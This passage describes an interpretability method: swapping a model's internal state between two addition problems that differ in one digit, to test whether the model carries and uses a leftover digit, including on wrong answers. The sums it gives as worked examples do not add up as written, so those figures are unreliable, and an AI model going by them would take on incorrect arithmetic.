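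Copying between splits has a further problem, because the correct next token is 315 in the L2R run and 831 in the R2L run. A better swap would use two L2R sums that differ only in the critical digit:

- 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36
- 834|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|715|36

If the state at 118 holds the leftover digit and the model uses it, copying that state from the second sum into the first should raise the fourth digit by 4. Satariyan and colleagues applied the same logic to their small multiplication networks, swapping the state just before a digit between problems with different carries and checking whether the digit changed by the difference between the carries, modulo 10.

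This test also works on wrong answers. Suppose the model writes 515 instead of 315. If the swap changes the answer to 915, the model is using the leftover digit and making its mistake in another step. If the first digit stays 5 or changes without a pattern, the leftover digit probably isn't reaching the answer from that position. Repeating the swap at earlier layers and at the operand tokens could show where the digit is lost.
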